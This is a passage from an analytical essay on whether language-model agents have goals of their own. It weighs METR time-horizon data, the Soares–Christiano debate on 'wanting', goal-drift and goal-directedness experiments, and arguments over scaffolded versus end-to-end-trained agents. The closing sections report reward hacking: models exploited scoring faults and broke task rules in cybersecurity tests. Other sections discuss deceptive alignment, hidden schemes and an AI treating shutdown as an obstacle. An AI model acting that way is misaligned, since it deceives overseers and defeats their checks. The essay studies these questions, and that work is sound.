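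There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, though together they don't come close to cancelling a hundredfold increase. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies were training their models to do anyway. Passing an automatic test also does not guarantee that the work is acceptable. Human maintainers of software projects rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

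By mid-2026, METR was running short of sufficiently hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model completed some tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was continuing and becoming harder to measure.

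### What still fails

The remaining failures look different from Auto-GPT's. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably run research projects lasting several weeks. In a later assessment, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another recent Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

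METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two that called for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the tests and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

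Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which the research group Epoch AI tried those two models and four others on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results.

A few older faults remain in milder form. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers whose agent stops before finishing the work, or whose coding agent duplicates existing code instead of merging it.

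The contrast between proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing a useful test is what one would expect if end-to-end training caused most of the progress. A proof checker can automatically reward every successful attempt during training, and it can also flag a wrong step immediately while an agent works. Nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to score a research idea. *Teaching AI to reason* had already noted that reinforcement learning helps most where answers are verifiable, as in coding. But judgment may also be harder to learn, and Epoch's standard for an employee is stricter than a benchmark's pass mark. In late 2026, an agent's chances on a long task depend heavily on whether something outside the model can alert it to its mistakes.

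## Whether failure showed that the models had no goals

One argument for the model claim is that if GPT-4 had goals of its own, it would have pursued them in 2023, when Auto-GPT and BabyAGI gave it memory, tools and permission to act. The agents pursued nothing effectively, not even the goals their users had typed in, so on this argument GPT-4 had no goals. Nate Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023 partly to answer people who were saying that language models had "turned out to be not very want-y" and that anyone who had predicted agents should admit it.

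Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, took a related position in June 2023 while proposing an update to Drexler's 2019 report. He accepted that GPT-4 was far more general than the services Drexler had described, which counted against the report. But he thought Drexler had been right to expect many AIs instead of one huge system acting as a single entity. Barnett wrote that GPT-4 was "just a bounded service" and did not plot with other copies of itself to achieve long-term goals.

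Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that companies did sell language models as services, but that this had "more to do with business strategy than their underlying nature". He expected the products to become more like agents. He thought dangerous AI would most likely come from enlarging language models, putting them in loops like Auto-GPT's and letting them keep learning while in use. He also thought the copies of GPT-4 already had much of the unity Drexler had doubted, since they shared memories and largely the same values. Barnett answered that a prompt could change those values and that nobody had yet seen the copies coordinate. Kokotajlo suggested making bets and revisiting the question in two years, and Barnett agreed that concrete forecasts might be worthwhile.

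Kokotajlo was right that the way a company sells a model reveals little about the model. Richards had turned GPT-4 into an agent of sorts with ordinary software and no access to its weights. But Barnett was describing what GPT-4 did, and in June 2023 his description was accurate. The remaining dispute was whether the agents' failures gave it any further support.

### Incompetent agents and services fail alike

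The argument from failure depends on the premise that a model with goals would have done visibly better. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone is undecided between two possibilities. Either GPT-4 in a loop is only a service, or it is a weak agent that does try to steer toward a goal. Suppose also that the service would fail a long task 95% of the time and the weak agent 90% of the time. After one failure, the probability that GPT-4 is only a service becomes:

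(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

The failure barely changes the probability that GPT-4 in a loop was a service, because a service and an incompetent agent were both likely to fail. If the alternative to a service were a competent agent that failed only 10% of the time, the same failure would raise that probability to about 90%. The record of 2023 is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 in a loop was not a competent agent, but very weak evidence that it was not an agent at all.

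The agents' failures had shared causes, such as poor feedback and a lack of training on long tasks, so later failures added little new evidence to the first. Even if the failures had been independent, ten in a row would have raised the 51% only to 63%.

The premise also assumes that observers would recognise a model's own goal. Failure at a user's task is compatible with a hidden goal as well as with none, because a model that cared about something else would also neglect the task. Weather-Master only had to subtract 9 from 12, but it spent eight calls polishing and reviewing a program because it was following the latest comments in its prompt. A desire for tidy code is an implausible explanation, since nothing suggests that the same model would seek out code reviews when given a different job. A goal of the model's own should push many separate runs in the same direction, so comparing the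 failures with one another might reveal it, but counting them cannot.

### Soares's thesis that the two are one fact

Soares accepted that the models of 2023 showed little sign of wanting things, but he argued that this was "more-or-less the same fact" as their failure at long tasks. In his view, people who expected agents therefore had no reason to be surprised by either.

Soares argues that a plan made at the start of a long task will not survive, because the world is large and keeps producing surprises. To succeed, an AI has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to pursuing the same target. If it switched to a new target at every obstacle, it would rarely reach any of them. In the behaviourist sense Soares uses, an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever happens inside the machine. People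 might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system that has to pursue some target to do well in training need not end up pursuing the one its designers intended. His example is human evolution. Early humans behaved as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they wanted good food, warmth and friends, and their descendants invented birth control. An AI could likewise learn to want a mixture of things that merely accompanied success in training. Once it was good at getting past obstacles, it would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

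If Soares is right, the argument from failure is correct that the agents of 2023 wanted little, but nobody can rely on that conclusion. It would stop being true as soon as engineers fixed the failures, which they were trying hard to do. A later reviewer of the essay found this point important though not new. People worried about AI and people hoping to sell it had the same observation in view, and the first group called it bad news while the second called it good. The reviewer also thought that it proved nothing about doom, because an AI might, for instance, want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity.

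### Christiano and Kokotajlo on what wanting means

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that ARC Evals belonged to, objected that Soares was using "wanting" in two senses. A language model asked how to achieve something will propose a method and suggest ways around any obstacles that appear. Nobody disputes this, and it already looks like wanting by Soares's definition. But the same model will give equally good advice to a user who asks how to achieve something else. The arguments for catastrophic risk need wanting in a narrower sense, in which people cannot easily change or test the AI's aims. On Christiano's account, Soares's essay defined wanting so broadly that long tasks implied it, then drew an alarming conclusion that depended on the narrower sense.

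Christiano also asked Soares to make a prediction by naming a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster, and he thought that people who had expected agents should be changing their minds at least a little. He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many situations may come to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it, whether its tasks are long or short.

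The dispute depends partly on whether long tasks can be broken into short questions. In an earlier comment that another participant brought into the discussion, Soares had argued that no one can write out a full plan in advance for something like a series of biology experiments. The plan would need a response to every possible result, including those nobody had imagined, so whatever does the reasoning has to stay involved as results arrive. Others asked why people could not simply ask the model after each result which action looks best now. The model's only goal might then be to give a good answer, much as an employee who thinks only about today can serve a manager who thinks about next year.

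Auto-GPT was a crude version of that arrangement. Its scaffold repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the next command, and any steering toward a distant goal came from the whole system. Soares is right that a long task needs something that keeps steering back toward the goal, but that something need not be the model. This objection is weaker for models that developers have trained by reward on whole long tasks, because that training can build the steering into the model.

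Kokotajlo agreed with Soares on the main point but conceded some related ones. He thought that wanting was a spectrum, and that language models with suitable training and prompts already wanted things, especially inside a scaffold like Auto-GPT's, though much less than humans do. He accepted the model claim for the models of the time, and said that it had never conflicted with his views. He considered whether people could see and control what an AI wanted to be a separate matter, and did not think it belonged in the definition.

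Separating the terms this way narrows the disagreement. Christiano and Kokotajlo agreed about how the agents of 2023 behaved but differed over how much that behaviour should worry anyone. That depends on where later systems would get their aims.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) proposes another meaning of agency, measuring what a system starts doing without instructions. It treats METR's time horizons as a measure of how much a system can do after someone tells it to act. An AI could complete a month-long project on request and still count as minimally agentic if it never began anything itself. This meaning is close to the model claim, and it makes failure at assigned tasks nearly irrelevant, since a system that succeeded at all of them could get the same score as one that failed.

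### Constantin's case that something was missing

In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023), the science and technology writer Sarah Constantin gave a more specific reason for thinking that systems like Auto-GPT were not real agents. She accepted that a powerful AI with goals would be extremely dangerous, but argued that nobody knew how to make a machine stick to a goal "coherently and persistently" and that current research was not close to finding out. She expected no solution in the 2020s and probably none in the 2030s.

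She thought the models lacked two abilities. The first was causal reasoning. An agent has to work out what its actions will bring about, and a model that has learned only which things occur together may not be able to. The second was keeping a goal when the way of describing the world changes. A chess engine trained on one format for recording the board generally cannot play from the same position in another format, whereas a person who learned that their basic picture of the world was mistaken could still look after their children.

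Constantin states in advance what the models lack and explains their failures by it, so the argument does not depend on the premise that a model with goals would succeed. As one defender of the essay put it, a prompt that calls for agency does not give the model that ability, so the model carries out the prompt badly.

Mowshowitz admired Constantin's essay but was not persuaded. He could not see how a working model of the world could leave out causes, so he expected language models to develop causal reasoning as they got better at modelling the world, without anyone aiming for it. He agreed that Auto-GPT lacked robust goals and thought this might be its fatal weakness. But he expected the software around the model to supply them, at least as well as humans manage, after years of tinkering by people across the internet. He was most confident that Constantin was wrong to see little financial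 incentive to solve these problems, since he could not imagine there being no payoff.

Constantin later wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the essay as written and now expected the industry to create full minds sooner or later. She thought she had underestimated how strongly large sums of money favour whoever finds the method that works. She still believed that agency involved something special that she did not fully understand and that current models lacked.

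Later events have contradicted her timetable more than her distinction. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in November 2026 pursued one goal through more than a day of difficulties, several years before she thought machines would do anything like it. Mowshowitz was right that the obstacle would be overcome, though training the models mattered more than he had suggested. But those agents worked in a single formal language, so their success is little evidence of whether an AI's goal would survive a change in its basic concepts.

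### Four hard cases

The definitions give different results for systems that are neither typical services nor typical agents. The table applies two tests. The first, which is Soares's, is whether the system steers past obstacles toward an outcome. The second, which is closer to what concerns Christiano, is whether the system's aim stays the same when its instructions change.

| Case | Steers past obstacles | Keeps its aim when instructions change |
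|---|---|---|
| Agent repeating one search forever | No | No sign of it |
| ChaosGPT | Slightly | No sign of it |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Yes, the aim is built in |
| Person with no memory and a notebook | Yes, if the notes are good | In part |

An agent that repeats the same search forever is persistent, but it is not adjusting its actions to reach a goal. An agent that wanted the information would try other words or another website. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) used repeated effort as a sign of motivation and ran into the problem that language models can get stuck producing the same output. Counting attempts cannot distinguish this from determination, but changing the situation can. If the search engine starts returning the answer and the agent keeps searching, no goal was guiding it.

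ChaosGPT narrowly passes the first test, since it tried to persuade its uncooperative helper and then went back to searching by itself. Its goal came entirely from its user, and it would presumably have pursued a goal about gardening just as persistently.

The chess engine is the most awkward case for the services view. It reaches checkmate whatever its opponent does, so Soares counts it as wanting to win to some degree, and no prompt will change its goal to losing. Yet Drexler's 2019 report treated game players as ordinary services. This was sensible because the game ends and the engine's calculations cover only the board. A system like this can therefore have a fixed goal of its own and still be a safe, bounded service, because its goal concerns so little of the world.

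GPT-4 inside Auto-GPT was much like a person who forgets everything once a minute and works from a notebook. Such a person could run a long errand with good notes but might buy the same loaf of bread several times with bad ones, and those failures would show nothing about whether they wanted anything. But if someone secretly wrote "poison the neighbours" in the notebook, most people would refuse, because their character does not depend on the notes. The model claim is about whether language models have anything comparable. Testing it requires changing a model's notes and observing what stays the same in its behaviour.

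### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, have since run experiments of roughly that kind, putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt gave each model a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from stakeholders then put pressure on the model to pursue the other goal, without ever instructing it to switch. The researchers compared the share of its budget that each model put into stocks that suited its original goal, with and without the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a goal-drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

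All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was cutting emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the model's only goal nearly eliminated the drift, and the more capable models responded most to the firmer wording. The aim therefore depended heavily on how the prompt expressed it, as the model claim would lead one to expect.

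Every model was easier to push from profit toward lower emissions than the reverse. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had preferences of their own or because the two sets of messages differed subtly. They also found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which companies train into their models. This is a slight sign that something besides the prompt influenced the models' choices.

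In a harder version of the test, the model had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions when the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking in some of them. Its only lapse was keeping a few old investments it should have sold.

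The researchers then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. Replacing the model's earlier replies with random sentences produced more drift. The models seemed to be imitating what they appeared to have done earlier, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The explanation matches what Sinha and colleagues found when they planted errors in a model's history.

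Within a year the basic test had become too easy for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 quarters in models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 quarters before a newer model took over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned the fund to that goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the fund experiments.

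In the version most like the altered notebook, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its original prompt to say that the goal was lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen. Claude usually switched when it reasoned first, which suggests that without reasoning it had followed the pattern of its past actions and overlooked the change, rather than made the old goal its own.

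Drift can also come from the scaffold. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes runs in which later prompts no longer contain the goal from runs in which they still contain it but the model fails to connect it with what it is doing. Only the second kind is evidence about the model. Weather-Master is an example of the second kind, since its four goals appeared at the top of every prompt.

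### Effort measured apart from ability

The illustrative calculation gave so little because ability and goals both affect success. Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to remove ability from the comparison. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own potential that a model achieves:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

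Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 cm high, a model is capable of building one of 18 cm, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random choices. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1, and a very capable one that hardly tries scores close to 0.

The tasks involved stacking three to five virtual blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a measuring tool that gave a slightly different reading each time. To see how accurate each model could be, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated how good its towers would be if it always measured that well. They tested eight models, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

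All the models measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, but it took only one and built a poor tower. Prompt length did not explain the decline. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little but did not close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort.

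Two of the eight, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were closely related to the model that Auto-GPT had used. Both were nearly perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had chosen. When they had to choose the arrangement and then build it, they did no better than the other models, so their goal-directedness was lower. This supports the argument from failure better than anything in the 2023 benchmarks, because it suggests that GPT-4 models failed partly by not using abilities they had. But it concerns only goals given in a prompt. The method also assumes that the small tasks reveal a model's full ability, and a model trained to keep its answers short could appear to lack effort.

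Models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness from task to task, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model. It did not closely follow how well the models performed. That counts against the strongest reading of Soares's thesis, on which being able to do long tasks and wanting things are the same. The two may only tend to increase together. But Soares was writing about large projects in a messy world, and the block tasks were in a very small, orderly setting and usually took fewer than a hundred steps.

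Researchers can also look for goals inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no difference, as one would expect if the goal's position was guiding it. The researchers then trained simple programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes could recover a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A model can evidently represent a goal internally and still make mistakes in pursuing it.

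The same model was also easy to distract. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but in grids with a key and no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The model seems to have learned from text that keys usually matter in games, though someone who saw only these runs might think it wanted keys.

Scaffolds can supply persistence that a model lacks. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect a set number of valid items and to stop only when a separate program had confirmed the count. On one type of task, agents with ordinary scaffolds never finished, while agents with a scaffold that kept a list of the remaining work succeeded in 25–50% of cases. By Soares's definition, only the second system wants the full count, although the difference between the two was record-keeping in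 ordinary software.

### Incoherence or the wrong goal

If an agent fails because it is pursuing some other goal, its failures should resemble one another. If it fails because it is muddled, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split each model's error into two parts:

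error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, such as choosing the same wrong answer 30 times, while variance is the part that changes, such as choosing a different wrong answer each time. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when all the error is bias and 1 when all of it is variance.

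Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

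A simpler experiment by Hägele and colleagues suggests why. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to follow a long path there without wandering.

Agents that run businesses fail in a similarly inconsistent way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how full the context window was. If a model had a stable goal of ruining the business, it would have failed more consistently.

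These findings make it unlikely that the agents of 2023 failed because they were secretly pursuing another goal. Hägele and colleagues also expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. But incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall, and even a small remaining bias could matter a great deal in a powerful system. Bias on a science question may also reflect an ordinary misconception rather than a goal. Every task had a clear right answer that matched what the researchers wanted, and they say that consistent errors could come to dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing.

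### What this means for Soares's prediction

Soares's main prediction was that AI would show more wanting-like behaviour as it improved at long tasks. The drift experiments fit this prediction, since GPT-4o mini lost track of its goal under pressure that hardly affected the much more capable models of the following year, and METR's time horizons grew several times longer over the same period. Incoherent failures fit it too, because on his account an agent that fails a long task has not kept turning back toward its target. But his definition nearly guarantees the connection, so the prediction's success is modest. The results on blocks and on record-keeping are evidence against treating wanting-like behaviour and skill at long tasks as literally the same thing.

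These experiments barely test his other prediction, that the targets would differ from the intended ones, which is the one that would refute the model claim. Nearly all of them gave the model a goal and measured how well it kept to it. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not cover goals acquired in training, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same about theirs. The models gave up profit more readily than they gave up cutting emissions, which is the closest any of these studies came to finding such a goal, but the researchers could not rule out that the wording of the emails explained the difference.

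## Whether goals written in a prompt are safer than goals trained into a model

Some optimists in 2023 accepted that agents were coming, so their argument did not depend on language models being services. They welcomed agents built like Auto-GPT because anyone can read and edit the text that holds such an agent's goal and plan. They considered a goal in a prompt safer than a goal in a model's weights, where nobody can simply look it up. How much that helps depends on how companies have built agents since, which both supporters and critics tried to forecast. Three years of development have tested most of their forecasts.

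### Christiano's case for scaffolds

Paul Christiano made the argument in the summer of 2023, when ARC Evals was deciding how much to publish about what its test agents could do. Some people in AI safety feared that publishing would help others build better agents. Christiano, writing at the team's request but only for himself, favoured publishing, partly because he thought better agents of this kind might be good for safety. He held this view tentatively and would have hesitated to speed up their development on purpose.

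Christiano thought a modest model in an elaborate scaffold would be safer than a much larger model in a plain loop, if both systems could do the same work.

Part of Christiano's reasoning was that an agent like Auto-GPT chooses each step by proposing what a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so the model's sense of what people find acceptable affects every step. Suppose developers instead train an agent by rewarding it for the money in an account at the end of the year. If fraud brings in more money, training makes fraud more likely, whether or not anyone would approve. Auto-GPT gets no such reward. It seemed to him that agents of this kind could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

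He also valued that the parts of such a system communicate in ordinary language. When a large job passes between calls as plans and notes, a person can see what the system is doing and has many places to step in.

The preference for smaller models comes from a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves another goal. Christiano thought this became more likely as developers optimised more complex models end to end. If a good scaffold lets a weaker model do the same job, the risk is lower.

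All of this applied to agents that people improve by engineering the scaffold. Christiano did not extend it to agents trained end to end, and he revised his text to make that clearer after a critic objected. One reader also doubted that scaffolds alone rule out reward hacking. If one model scores another's proposals and the system favours high-scoring ones, the proposing model may end up producing whatever the other scores highly.

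### Goals in plain English

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, had expressed a similar hope within days of Auto-GPT's release, in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023). He was mostly alarmed. He expected an internet full of such agents within a year, and ChaosGPT made him viscerally afraid of AI for the first time. But he thought parts of the safety problem might be much easier than people had assumed, because these agents take their goals in English, reason about them somewhat as people do and leave a record that anyone can read.

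He acknowledged that this approach has limits. Someone still has to choose a good goal, and he was appalled by a suggestion to give agents the top-level goal of "reducing suffering", presumably because an agent could achieve it by killing everyone who suffers. An agent can also misread its starting goal or lose it among subgoals, and if the model keeps learning, its behaviour will shift. Training might also give the model goals that nobody wrote down.

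The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini developed the idea furthest, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They start from failures of older systems trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. In another, researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

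The proposed remedy is to write the agent's goal in a file. A person can tell a language agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones, and GPT-4 would not interpret that as an instruction to flip a brick over. The person can also explain that keys are only a means of opening chests. The same file can include rules such as "Do not harm humans", and anyone can read it to see the agent's goals.

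This argument works only if a model that knows what a user means also acts on it. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-4, since nobody had rewarded it for stacking bricks by any measure. It is less reasonable for a model that has been rewarded for passing tests. The example of the keys has not held up completely either, because the small language model in Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments sometimes collected a key it had no use for. A stronger model might not make this mistake, but understanding language did not prevent it in this one.

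Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimated how much difference language agents would make. They began with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's figures for how likely people are to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with catastrophic results, if someone builds it. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the overall probability.

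| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

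The paper summarizes this as a fall of about one order of magnitude, but its two calculations give a 200-fold fall and a fivefold fall. The results differ only because the calculations turn the words "very substantially" and "moderately" into different numbers. The calculations show where the benefit is supposed to come from, but they provide no independent evidence that it exists.

The two philosophers considered whether the model inside the agent might have goals of its own. A future GPT-10, asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, might write a plan that secretly served another purpose. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its replies are driving an agent, so it would have no reason to mislead and would not know how its replies would affect the agent's actions. The model's weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so it would have to record any long-term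 scheme in the agent's notes, where people could find it.

The premise about what the model knows was already false of Auto-GPT, which put the agent's name and role at the top of every prompt. The premise that the weights are fixed was true of Auto-GPT and is still true of most agents while they run. But it doesn't cover how the weights were trained beforehand, and companies have since trained models inside loops like Auto-GPT's for this kind of work.

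A reader of the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted online raised a different objection, that the world will change in ways the underlying model has no concepts for. If developers have to wait for people to invent those concepts and produce training text about them, language agents may be too slow to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede a related point, that language agents might do badly at tasks that require know-how or experiment, which would give developers a reason to invest more in reinforcement learning.

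Another philosopher, Yum, objected in 2024 that an AI that is easier to align is also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns, but answered that the original paper was about people losing control of an AI, not about people using one to do harm. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it means ChaosGPT falls outside the paper's argument, since the safety of an agent that faithfully pursues a written goal depends on the person who writes the goal.

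### Where the agency comes from

A model trained only to predict text is not an agent, but it can become part of one. In 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, considered three ways this could happen. The model might imitate an agent from its training text. The scaffold might supply the agency by putting a goal into the prompts and acting on the replies. Or developers might create agency by fine-tuning, which here means further training toward some measured result, because a model that pursues the result will tend to score better.

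Cotton-Barratt thought imitation was mostly unimportant because it was unlikely to produce a very competent agent. Fine-tuning for agency scared him because, by default, nobody would understand the goals it produced. A scaffold, by contrast, gives people what he called read access to the system's explicit thoughts and write access to its goals.

He therefore said developers could safely fine-tune a model to give truthful and helpful answers, but should not fine-tune it to be effective at getting large things done in the world. They should also be wary of choosing a scaffold by an intensive automated search on one fixed task, because the search might select a scaffold whose messages carry a goal in a form people cannot read. He hoped agents built within these limits would work well enough for the field to agree on norms against the risky kind of training.

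The AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods using more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. Cotton-Barratt took seriously the possibility that training everything together could overtake readable scaffolds in the same way. He replied that readable systems can use more computation too, and that people might accept some loss of efficiency to keep them. His most important concession was that a model's readable plans are less trustworthy if training has already given it aims, because it may have a reason to misstate them.

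In his exchange with Barnett in June 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether future agents' goals would be in the prompt or in the weights. He predicted a mixture, with goals increasingly in the weights. Training might put them there by accident, and companies were also putting values there deliberately, for example by training on human feedback.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Christiano was describing a technology that barely existed. Auto-GPT "does not actually work", he wrote, and he knew of no reasonable task on which splitting a problem among several calls did better than one good prompt. He also did not accept that the model in each call was simply solving a task that a person could understand. He thought training on human feedback had left models with a messy mixture of objectives, including a tendency to flatter the user.

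He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, because that was the quickest way to make them work. These agents would not be easy to check or align, and he considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop. If agents were going to be built this way, making them more popular would not help.

Another participant offered Voyager, the Minecraft agent, as a counterexample, and Habryka agreed it was a good one. The participant also argued that because training is expensive, for many tasks someone would build a clumsy but passable scaffold before any company trained a model to do the job. Habryka suspected that people outside the companies built scaffolds because they could not train GPT-4, and that OpenAI would probably use reinforcement learning with a much simpler scaffold.

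Christiano doubted that developers could compete using scaffolding alone, without any reinforcement learning. He proposed using written reasoning and decomposition to get better answers, then training the model on the results. He cared most about the source of the reward, and preferred that an overseer judge each proposed action before anyone carried it out. A business agent would then earn its reward because a reviewer found its plan sound, even if nobody ever used the plan. Rewarding the agent for the money the business later made would bring back the problem of the fraudulent accounts. He thought there was a good chance that judging actions in advance would also prove uncompetitive, and that developers would then have to carefully add rewards based on outcomes.

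### How companies went on to train agents

Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked, probably smaller than the effect of training on human feedback. He was wrong, since end-to-end training is the most likely reason that agents became able to recover from errors and finish long tasks. Habryka correctly forecast that developers would do more of it and that it would make a big difference. Companies also mostly rewarded outcomes, such as whether a program passed a test, and Christiano had wanted to approach that kind of reward with care.

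Christiano offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgments, its performance with written reasoning and its performance with tools would widen. They did, as illustrated by the difference between the additions DeepSeek's models could do with and without reasoning. But much of the widening came from reinforcement learning, whereas Christiano had attributed the value of written reasoning almost entirely to models copying how people write out their thoughts.

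Habryka's claim that decomposition added almost nothing was too strong even for 2023, because on several benchmarks a better scaffold multiplied the same model's score. His guess about simpler scaffolds has held up better, since a general set of tools was enough for the second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That project still divided the work into parts, but the models did much of the dividing, which human designers did in Christiano's account.

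### Cheating on tasks

METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that models got impossibly high scores on some of its tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring. When METR's staff asked, the models could explain that users did not want this. The models evidently understood the English and cheated anyway, which is the gap in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument.

The UK government's AI Security Institute later looked for the same behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. No prompt encouraged cheating. A second model read each run, including the reasoning, and flagged violations. It may have missed some, so the institute treated its figures as minimums. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated,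 and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

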